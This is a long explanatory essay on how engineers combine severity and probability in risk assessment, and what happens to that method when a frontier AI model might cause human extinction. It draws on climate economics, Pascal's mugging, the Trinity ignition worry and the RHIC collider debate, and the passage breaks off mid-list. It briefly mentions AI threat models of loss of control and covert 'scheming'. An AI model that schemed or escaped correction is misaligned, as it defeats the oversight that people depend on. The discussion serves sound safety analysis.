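# Severity, probability and the decision to deploy frontier AI models that might cause existential harm

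## How engineers combine severity and probability to judge a risk

Engineers use risk assessment to decide whether a machine, plant or process that could hurt people is safe enough to use. For each danger, they estimate how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have worked this way for decades. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have adopted much of the same vocabulary to argue that a new model is safe enough to release. However, some of the harms they consider, up to human extinction, are far outside the range of accidents that shaped the method.

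### The basic terms

Many safety standards take their terms from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which was written for the committees that draft such standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *harm* means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. Petrol in a garage is a hazard, a spark beside an open can is a hazardous event, and the resulting burns are the harm. *Risk* is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

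ISO/IEC define *safety* as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe product still carries some risk, and calling it safe always involves a judgement about how much risk people will tolerate. ISO/IEC base that judgement on society's current values and on what designers can achieve at a sensible cost, and they want committees to revisit it as technology improves. (British law uses its own test, "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.) ISO/IEC also advise against using the word as a label. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because a buyer may read the second as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

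### The steps of an assessment

The assessor first works out who will use the product, who else it might affect, what the supplier intends it for, and how people will predictably misuse it. A supplier cannot cite the manual to dismiss misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour. The assessor then lists every hazard across the product's life, from installation through maintenance to disposal, estimates the severity and probability of each, and compares the result with the tolerable level. If the risk is too high, the designers reduce it and the assessor estimates it again, repeating these steps until the remaining risk is tolerable.

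Severity and probability estimates each need a convention before anyone can compare them. In its safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an American military test site, the Department of the Air Force (2026) treats a probability as meaningless unless it comes with a period of exposure. For example, an aircraft with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident per flight would average one accident every two years if it made 500 flights a year. For severity, assessors at Arnold rate the worst *credible* outcome, meaning one that is reasonable to suppose or that has happened before.

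ISO/IEC also rank the ways to reduce a risk. Inherently safe design comes first, which means removing the hazard or changing the product so that it can do less damage. Guards and protective devices come next, and instructions to the user come last. They use this order because a property of the design tends to stay effective, whereas guards break or people take them off, and users do not always read instructions. Designers also have to check that a safeguard against one danger does not create another that is just as bad.

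Someone must then decide whether to accept the residual risk, and engineers call this person or body the *risk owner*. IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a glossary for the oil-drilling industry, repeats the international definition of a risk owner as whoever has both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. Without authority, the owner could be blamed for risks they had no power to change, and a manager who wasn't accountable could approve dangers without facing any consequences. The risk owner can accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it, and the decision is recorded either way. The Department of the Air Force counts risks that nobody has identified as part of the residual risk, so the owner accepts more than the listed hazards.

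### The risk matrix

Engineers often judge a risk with a *risk matrix*, a table with severity along one side and probability along the other. The best-known example comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 standard for system safety. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega told an industry conference (*MIL-STD-882E*, 2024) that the Pentagon was considering whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard, but the rules at Arnold still applied the 2023 edition in May 2026.

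| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability class, "eliminated", is for hazards that the designers have removed. An injury is catastrophic if it causes at least one death or permanent total disability, critical if it causes a permanent partial disability, marginal if it causes the loss of at least one working day, and negligible if it is less severe. A site can assign numbers to the probability classes. At Arnold, "occasional" means one failure in 100 to 999 cycles of operation, "remote" one in 1,000 to 999,999, and "improbable" one in a million or rarer.

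These probability bands are so wide that a failure that occurs once in 2,000 cycles falls in the same row as one that occurs once in 900,000, although the first is 450 times as likely. The severity columns are also uneven, and the Department of the Air Force warns that a step down in severity is not equivalent to a step down in probability. Engineers can therefore use the matrix to sort hazards, but they should not read its cells as products of two numbers. The matrix also fails for extinction because its catastrophic column has no upper limit, so one death and a million deaths both fall in it.

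The risk level determines who may accept the risk. At Arnold, a high risk needs approval from the commander of the whole complex, and that approval lapses after one year. A serious risk needs approval from a group or division head, which lapses after two years, and a medium or low risk needs approval from a squadron head, which lapses after three. If the residual risk of injury to people is still high, the analysis does not go forward for review.

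### One hazard, before and after

When a warehouse forklift carries a raised load, the hazard is that it is top-heavy. The hazardous event is that it tips over on a fast corner, and the harm is that it crushes the driver. If the assessor expects this to happen to about one in 500 trucks over their service life, the risk matrix rates the risk as "high", because the severity is catastrophic and the probability is occasional.

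One possible safeguard is a device that limits the truck's speed when the wheels turn. Fewer trucks then tip over, but a driver whose truck does tip is no better off. Another safeguard is a strong frame around the seat, with a belt. Trucks still tip over as often, but the driver now survives with, say, a permanently damaged arm.

| Safeguards | Severity | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
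| None | Catastrophic | Occasional | High |
| Speed limiter | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious |
| Frame and belt | Critical | Occasional | Serious |
| Both | Critical | Remote | Medium |

Either safeguard lowers the verdict by one grade, but each acts on a different factor. Under Department of the Air Force rules, a measure against the cause generally lowers probability, and a measure against the effect generally lowers severity. Seat belts, sprinklers and first-aid kits act on the effect and can never count towards a lower probability. An analyst who claims an improvement in both factors, as in the last row, has to state which measure produced each improvement.

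Two further rules at Arnold limit how much credit analysts can give safeguards. In most cases, no combination of safeguards may lower severity by more than one class, and analysts who claim a larger reduction must explain why. Safeguards that depend on people also get limited credit, because people make errors in safety-critical work at rates between one in a thousand and one in ten. A sign telling drivers to slow down could therefore never lower the truck's probability rating below "occasional", its starting level.

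### How reliable the protection must be

Some safeguards are machines that can themselves fail, such as a switch that shuts down an overheating boiler. The assessed risk determines how rarely such a safeguard may fail, and engineers express this requirement as a *safety integrity level*. *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) describes the level as a measure of the performance that a safety function must reach. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels. For safeguards that act only occasionally, level 1 allows fewer than one failure in every ten times the safeguard is needed. Each further level divides that limit by ten, so level 4 allows fewer than one in ten thousand. Suppose a boiler without a cut-off switch would burst once in 50 years, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The switch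 may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which requires level 2.

Engineers often lack such precise numbers. The chart in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* assigns a safety integrity level using four rougher questions: how severe the consequences are, how much of the time people are exposed, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the event is. At the worst end of the chart, a single electronic safety system is not enough. Abrahamsen and Røed caution that any probability rests on background knowledge, and that an analyst who goes straight to the number can hide the uncertainties in that knowledge, including those that lead to surprises.

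### The safety case and its two audiences

A *safety case* sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should consider a system safe enough for a particular use. It gives a reason to believe the system is safe, which a list of hazards and a filled-in matrix do not provide on their own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts: objectives that state what "safe enough" means, arguments that explain why the system meets them, evidence that supports the arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the case holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, because a reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

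For the forklift, the objective might be to keep the driver's risk at medium or lower. The argument would be that the limiter and the frame achieve this, and the evidence would be cornering tests and crash tests. The scope might be a flat floor and loads of up to two tonnes. If the warehouse buys a ramp, the owner needs a new case, even if the old tests were good.

Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with rulebooks. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries complained that a company could follow every design rule without asking whether its plant as a whole was safe. A safety case requires the company to address that question with an explicit argument. However, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already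 made. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

The argument has to persuade people both inside and outside the company. Inside, its reader is the risk owner, perhaps a chief executive or a board, who must decide whether to go ahead and will answer for the result. Outside are the regulators who may license the system, the customers who will use it, and the public, who may bear the harm without having bought anything. Insiders can question the engineers and look at the raw data, but they have a commercial reason to want to go ahead. Outsiders have less of that motive and usually far less access. A regulator may therefore have good reason to doubt a case that satisfies a board, and the company has to publish enough for outsiders to check the reasoning themselves.

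### Frontier AI models as the system under assessment

An AI *model* is a trained program that answers questions, writes software and, increasingly, carries out long tasks on its own. A *frontier* model is a general-purpose one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. This generality makes the first step of the assessment harder. A forklift has an intended use and a short list of likely misuses, whereas a frontier model, as Buhl and colleagues point out, often goes to a large number of users who can use it for whatever they think of.

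Developers concentrate on a few hazardous events, which they usually call *threat models*. In one, a model helps somebody build a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. In another, it carries out a damaging cyberattack or helps a person do so. A third is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Developers also watch for automated AI research, in which models take over the work of building their successors. This may not injure anyone by itself, but it could bring about the other dangers before anyone can prepare safeguards against them.

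Engineers' habit of stating a unit for probability has not fully carried over to AI. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that cut the risk of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. They give no period of exposure. If these figures are rates per test, a risk owner cannot tell from them how often to expect the behaviour in a year of public use.

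Feakins and colleagues list limits on who may use a model, and guardrails on what it will do, among the measures that reduce the severity of the consequences. Under the Air Force's rule, most of these would count as reducing probability instead. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen makes an attack less likely, but if the attacker succeeds anyway, the disease is just as deadly. Vaccines, spare hospital beds and quick repairs to damaged networks reduce severity, as the frame and the belt do, but developers control few of these measures.

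## What happens to the calculation when the harm is human extinction

The simplest way to combine severity with probability is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten deaths then counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of one death, because each equals 0.1 expected deaths. Feakins and colleagues argue that this method is problematic for frontier AI. They write that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would "appear to be infinite", given the scale of the harm.

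### Why infinite severity gives no answer

Risk can be calculated as p × S, where p is the probability of a harm and S is its severity. If the severity of extinction is infinite, the risk is infinite for every p above zero, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction ranks the same as a one-in-ten chance. A safeguard that reduced the chance from one in ten to one in a billion would make extinction a hundred million times less likely but leave the calculated risk infinite.

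The calculation also fails when deploying the model and holding it back are both dangerous. A developer that holds a model back might leave the market to a less careful competitor, or the world might face a pandemic without a vaccine that the model would have helped find. If holding back leaves any chance of extinction, its expected loss is infinite too. The difference between the two expected losses is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the risk owner cannot use the calculation to choose between them.

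One could still treat extinction as infinitely bad and rank options by their probability of causing it, but then the smallest difference in probability would outweigh any ordinary benefit. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would justify giving up all of modern medicine, provided that giving it up did not itself make extinction more likely.

Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP as the solution, since it lets a risk owner stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than they achieve. However, that test works only if the benefit is finite. If every reduction in probability prevents an infinite expected loss, no cost is grossly disproportionate.

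The premise that extinction is infinitely bad is weak, because extinction would kill about eight billion people, an enormous but finite number. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, similarly objects to economic models that put an infinite value on avoiding total ruin, arguing that the value should be very large but finite. Once severity is finite, multiplying it by probability gives a usable result again, but somebody has to choose the number for severity.

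### A price on the people alive today

Governments often put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the *value of a statistical life*. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then has an expected cost of $80 billion, and a safeguard that halves that chance is worth $40 billion.

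The price per life is itself a rough estimate. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) sets it at about a hundred times a person's annual consumption and hopes to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. If average consumption worldwide is around $10,000 a year, his rule gives $1 million per person and cuts the total to a tenth.

Scaling the price up in this way is also doubtful. People reveal it by trading modest sums against small risks to their own lives, in a world that will continue if they die. The total of $80 quadrillion is several hundred times annual world output, so nobody could pay it. Extinction would also destroy institutions, languages and knowledge that outlast individuals. Weitzman therefore thinks the relevant quantity is closer to the value of a "statistical civilization", which he presumes is much higher and admits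 is far vaguer.

Counting deaths also leaves out some existential harms. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but nobody died, the calculated harm would be zero.

### Future generations

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

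In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives human extinction could prevent. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ future lives. At $10 million each, they are worth $10²³, more than a million times the value of everyone now alive.

| Chance of extinction | Expected cost, present lives only | Expected cost, future lives included |
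|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $100 quintillion |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $100 quadrillion |
| 1 in a billion | $80 million | $100 trillion |

If future lives count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is a greater expected loss than the certain death of everyone alive today, counting only their own lives. Even a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected cost roughly equal to the world's annual economic output.

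Some philosophers reject the step that produces these numbers. Jan Narveson, for example, held that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create extra people who would be happy. On this view an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is then terrible because of the people it kills, so the second column of the table is the right one.

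Parfit replied that this view has trouble explaining what is wrong in cases almost everyone would condemn. Suppose a government chooses to use up the planet's resources, and the choice changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, everyone alive owes their existence to that choice. They are poor, but the choice did not make them worse off, because without it they would not have been born. If only harm to particular people counts, the government did nothing wrong to them.

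Economists can also reduce the weight of future lives by discounting them. If a life counts for 1% less with each year of delay, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives count as about a billion present ones, and including them raises the total only from $80 quadrillion to $90 quadrillion. But the *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, argued for discounting welfare at a rate close to zero, and many philosophers see no reason why a person's date of birth should affect how much their life matters.

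So the severity changes by a factor of more than a million depending on the answer to a question in moral philosophy that no test of a model could settle. Pindyck allows for future generations by suggesting "some multiple – even a large multiple" of the value of a statistical life, but does not say which multiple.

### The top class of a risk matrix

A risk matrix doesn't solve this problem, even though the assessor only has to pick a severity class. Under the US military standard, a one-in-two-million risk of extinction would rate "medium", the same as an equal risk of a single death. At Arnold, a squadron head could accept either risk for three years.

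Engineers doubted risk matrices long before anyone applied them to AI. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) objected that national and international standards had spread them widely with little research into whether they improve decisions. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, a fault he called range compression.

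A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one hazard kills one person once in 500 operating cycles, and another kills a thousand people once in 2,000 cycles. Both count as catastrophic, but under Arnold's probability bands the matrix rates the first "high" and the second only "serious", although the second causes 250 times as many expected deaths. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which an earlier edition of the military standard misorders two fuel leaks in this way. Cox warned that the ratings can be worse than random when the most severe hazards are also the rarest. Extinction risks are an extreme case of that pattern.

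Julian Talbot, who blogs about risk management, says many readers wrongly take Cox's article as condemning all risk matrices. Cox asked people to use them with caution and to explain the judgements built into them. Talbot adds that the article's only table of consequences defines severity poorly, so a matrix with better definitions might work better.

Extending a risk matrix to cover extinction would not settle how much less likely an extinction must be than a plane crash before the two are equally acceptable. Ten severity columns, each covering ten times as many deaths as the one before, would stretch from a single death to the whole population, and extra rows could divide up everything rarer than one in a million. But someone would still have to write a verdict in each new cell, and to do that they would need to have already decided how the two risks compare.

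### A limit on probability alone

A risk owner who cannot decide how severe extinction would be could leave severity out and set a maximum probability, such as one in a million per deployment. Physicists and AI researchers have both proposed such limits. This avoids the argument about future generations and gives engineers a definite target.

However, any limit on the acceptable probability of extinction implies a monetary value for humanity. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in return for a benefit worth $1 billion has valued humanity at no more than $1 quadrillion, an eightieth of the figure for present lives. A developer that refuses the same bargain has set a higher value. Both have judged how severe extinction would be, and outsiders will find that judgement harder to criticise if nobody has written it down.

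Risks that are each within the limit also add up across deployments. If every deployment may carry a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and the industry makes a thousand deployments, the combined chance could approach one in a thousand. A company already under the limit also has no reason to reduce its risk further, even if a cheap safeguard would halve the remaining risk.

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a test for whether an analyst can safely ignore events below some probability. For example, a building code might plan only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and so ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The analyst repeats the calculation with the cut-off at 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance barely changes, the analyst can safely ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it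 keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the rarest earthquakes determine the answer and no cut-off is safe. Nordhaus calls this second case *strong tail dominance*.

Anyone who ignores extinction risks with a probability below one in a million may be discarding an expected loss of almost $80 billion, even counting only the people alive now. Weitzman criticises analysts who use such cut-offs for arguing, in effect, that a small, imprecise probability should be set to exactly zero.

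### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have studied a closely related problem in climate policy. They consider a range of outcomes, each worse and less likely than the last, and ask whether the expected loss is finite.

The calculations use *utility*, a measure of how well off people are, and *marginal utility*, the utility added by one more unit of consumption. In a common formula, marginal utility is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar adds four times as much utility for someone who has lost half their consumption as it did before the loss, and 10,000 times as much for someone who has lost 99%. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility grows without limit.

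How much this matters depends on the probability of the extreme outcomes. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls exponentially or faster in a *thin-tailed* distribution and more slowly in a *fat-tailed* one. Pindyck compares one of each for global warming by the end of the century, both chosen to give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 °C.

| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
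|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6 °C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10 °C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20 °C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The two distributions agree at 4.5 °C but differ by a factor of almost 400 at 20 °C. Pindyck knows of no data that could show which is right.

Weitzman argues that uncertainty itself tends to produce fat tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. An analyst who estimates the width from a limited number of observations must allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number turns the distribution back into a bell curve.

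In these tails, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls, so the expected value of saving one more unit of consumption for the future is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the *dismal theorem*. Read literally, it implies that society should sacrifice nearly all its output to reduce greenhouse gas emissions even slightly. Weitzman instead treats it as a warning against cost-benefit analyses that leave out the worst outcomes because their probabilities are small.

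This infinity has a different origin from the one Feakins and colleagues describe. In Weitzman's calculation, it comes from adding up an endless series of worse and worse outcomes, in all of which consumption stays above zero. The remedy is to *bound* the utility function, which means setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be in the calculation.

Weitzman adds a minimum level of consumption that stands for death or the end of civilisation. The minimum depends on how much a society would pay to avoid a small chance of its own destruction. With η = 2, a society that values its survival at 100 times annual consumption has a minimum of about 1% of present consumption, and one that values it at 1,000 times has a minimum of about 0.1%. Marginal utility at the minimum rises from about 10,000 times its present level to about a million times. A tenfold increase in the value placed on survival therefore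 gives the worst case a hundred times the weight, and nobody knows what that value is.

Pindyck prefers to stop marginal utility from rising above a chosen level of warming. In his simplified model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level. With η = 2, marginal utility is therefore (1 + T)², starting from 1 when there is no warming. His formulas lead to these averages for the two distributions:

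| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 °C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 10 °C, the shape of the tail makes little difference, which supports Pindyck's view that the infinity came from an unrealistic utility function. But the other rows support Weitzman, because the fat-tailed answer keeps growing as the limit rises, while the thin-tailed answer stays the same. An analyst who uses a fat-tailed distribution therefore gets a finite answer, but it depends largely on the limit they choose.

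### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus had built one of the best-known models of climate economics, and Weitzman's argument cast doubt on its results. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

He developed the reply in his 2010 paper, where he pointed out that fat tails produce an infinite loss only if they are very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. To see how fat real tails are, he looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of his observations, but the worst collapses were too rare for the theorem to apply unless η was at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

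We can learn little about extinction from this evidence. Every country in the sample had neighbours that could trade with it or send aid, and the most extreme observations all came from one country, Liberia. Nordhaus himself offers the collapses as an analogy, since nobody has data on the whole world's consumption approaching zero.

Nordhaus's evidence on temperature is stronger. He used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could not warm the planet by much more than about 12 °C. If physics imposes a maximum, the tail ends there and the calculation no longer gives an infinite result.

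Nordhaus also objected to what the usual utility function implies about spending. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit Earth. Under that function, society should pay however small the probability of impact, even if it is 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, because real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be prohibitively expensive.

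How much a finite value helps depends on its size. If present lives are valued at $80 quadrillion in total, deflecting the asteroid is worth $10 trillion only if the chance of impact is above one in 8,000. If Bostrom's future lives count in full, the break-even probability falls to one in ten billion, the first of the probabilities that Nordhaus found absurd.

Weitzman (2009) had already made this point in general terms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Anyone can remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution, he wrote, but they are left with an uncomfortably large number that depends on obscure details of how they did it. Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models. Weitzman thought that when Nordhaus complained about its extreme results, he was conceding that his own conclusions depended on assumptions nobody could check.

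By 2011 Nordhaus and Weitzman were closer than their exchange suggests. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when analysts should use cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman had never wanted to abandon it, but he wanted economists to try many assumptions about the extremes and tell politicians openly when the answer depended on them.

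Nordhaus and Weitzman both mention AI in passing. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among possible tail events, and Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" with pandemics, asteroids and a few other potential disasters. In 2009, Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying of these, and he judged each danger by how much people know that could help them put bounds on the risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from known orbits and past collisions, whereas nobody has seen a planet absorb so much carbon dioxide so quickly. By that standard, the most capable AI models are at least as worrying as climate change, because developers have only a few years of experience with them and no equivalent of the ice-core record from which to infer a limit to the harm.

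### Pascal's mugging

If an enormous but finite harm can determine a decision however improbable it is, the method is open to abuse. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue.

In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people somewhere else if you refuse. You think the chance he is telling the truth is one in 10²⁰. He then says that he will kill 10³⁰ people. The expected number of deaths is ten billion, so if you decide by multiplying probability by severity, you must hand over the wallet. Lowering your estimate does not help unless you lower it to zero, because he can always name a larger number.

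Applied to AI, this reasoning would let anyone block any model by describing a barely possible way it could cause extinction. A developer could equally claim that its next model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing some future extinction and must therefore be deployed at once. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance in either direction is worth 10,000 expected lives, so the decision would depend on which side could invent more such scenarios.

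One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but this brings back the problem of where to put the cut-off. Another is to bound the utility function, so that adding zeros to the stranger's number eventually makes no difference. The same bound also means that additional real deaths eventually make no difference. If it is close to the value of eight billion lives, losing all future generations as well adds almost nothing to the harm, and whoever chose the bound has answered Parfit's question without arguing for the answer.

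A better response may be that a claim should become less believable as it gets bigger. A stranger who says he can kill 10³⁰ people is less credible than one who says he can kill ten. If his credibility falls faster than the number of deaths he threatens rises, larger threats carry less expected harm. This is the thin-tailed case, and Weitzman asked a similar question about climate change, which was how fast the probability of a disaster falls compared with the growth in its harm. However, the argument works best against made-up numbers. Eight billion is the size of the world's population, and a danger to everyone is not implausible merely because there are so many of us.

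Pascal's mugging is an objection only to acting on tiny probabilities. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in a given year. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 trillion, even without counting future people. Whether a developer can dismiss an extinction risk as a Pascal's mugging therefore depends on how low the probability is and how good the evidence is for that estimate.

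## The first atomic test and the particle colliders

Physicists have at least twice considered whether their work might destroy all life on Earth and then gone ahead with it. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, tested the first one in New Mexico. Some of its scientists had worried that the heat might ignite the atmosphere. From 1999, physicists and their critics argued over whether two particle colliders could create something that would consume the planet. The main calculations from both cases are public, so outsiders can see what the physicists counted as safe enough.

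### Igniting the atmosphere

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. Light atoms release energy when they fuse, but they fuse only at extreme temperatures. In Nautilus's retelling, Robert Oppenheimer warned Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, that a fission bomb might be hot enough to fuse hydrogen in the oceans or nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding atoms enough to fuse as well, the reaction would spread across the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* traces the worry to calculations by Edward Teller, who also raised it with Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division.

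Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946. They reasoned that a fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it.

To estimate the energy gain, the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Their main concern was nitrogen. Nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, so the physicists assumed that every collision causes a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy stays where it is produced.

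The air loses energy mainly by radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, the electrons radiate when nuclei deflect them, and the radiation escapes because air is very transparent to it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller divided the energy loss by the energy gain to get a *safety factor*. If this factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. It stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, the factor would drop to 1 if the true gain were 60% higher than their figure.

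The physicists had two more reasons for confidence. First, to sustain the reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would carry away too much energy from a smaller one. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the core of the first bomb weighed about six kilograms. Second, in such a large fireball, escaping radiation would take more energy from hot electrons by colliding with them, a process called inverse Compton scattering. The reaction would then die out within a few hundred metres.

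Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They left open a distant chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument convincing but points out that it contains no estimate of the probability of disaster.

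The report came 13 months after the July 1945 test, so nobody could have relied on it at the time. Scientists had considered the problem beforehand, but Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

Bethe's public statements also became firmer. Time reported that he told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Writing for fellow scientists, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". Thirty years later, in a reply covered in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition was simply impossible and that probability was irrelevant. Two American weapons physicists supported him in 1979. They calculated that even an ocean with 20 times the normal amount of deuterium,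 a heavy form of hydrogen, would need a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite it, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

### Compton's three in a million

In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton said he had decided not to proceed if the calculations showed more than a three-in-a-million chance of global catastrophe, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If it had been above that limit, he told her, it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

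Compton's figure of three in a million is doubtful. Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could have calculated it. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. Retellings also disagree on the number. Scientific American gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. But Compton apparently never corrected the interview, although it implied that he had been willing to risk everyone's life. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and believed it was about the highest risk he could accept.

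If so, Compton had set a limit on probability alone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so his limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. That may have seemed a small price for beating Germany to the bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The project was secret, so the people who would have died had no say in the matter. (Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, has since named a proposed AI risk figure the "Compton constant".)

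### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, traces the public alarm about it to the physicist Frank Wilczek, who was trying to calm people down. In 1999 a magazine printed a reader's letter about whether RHIC might create a black hole. Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce particles called strangelets. Although he considered a strangelet disaster implausible, the press was soon asking whether RHIC was safe.

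A strangelet would be a lump of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei do not contain. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this might convert the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

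Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a catastrophe:

- strange matter is stable in large amounts;
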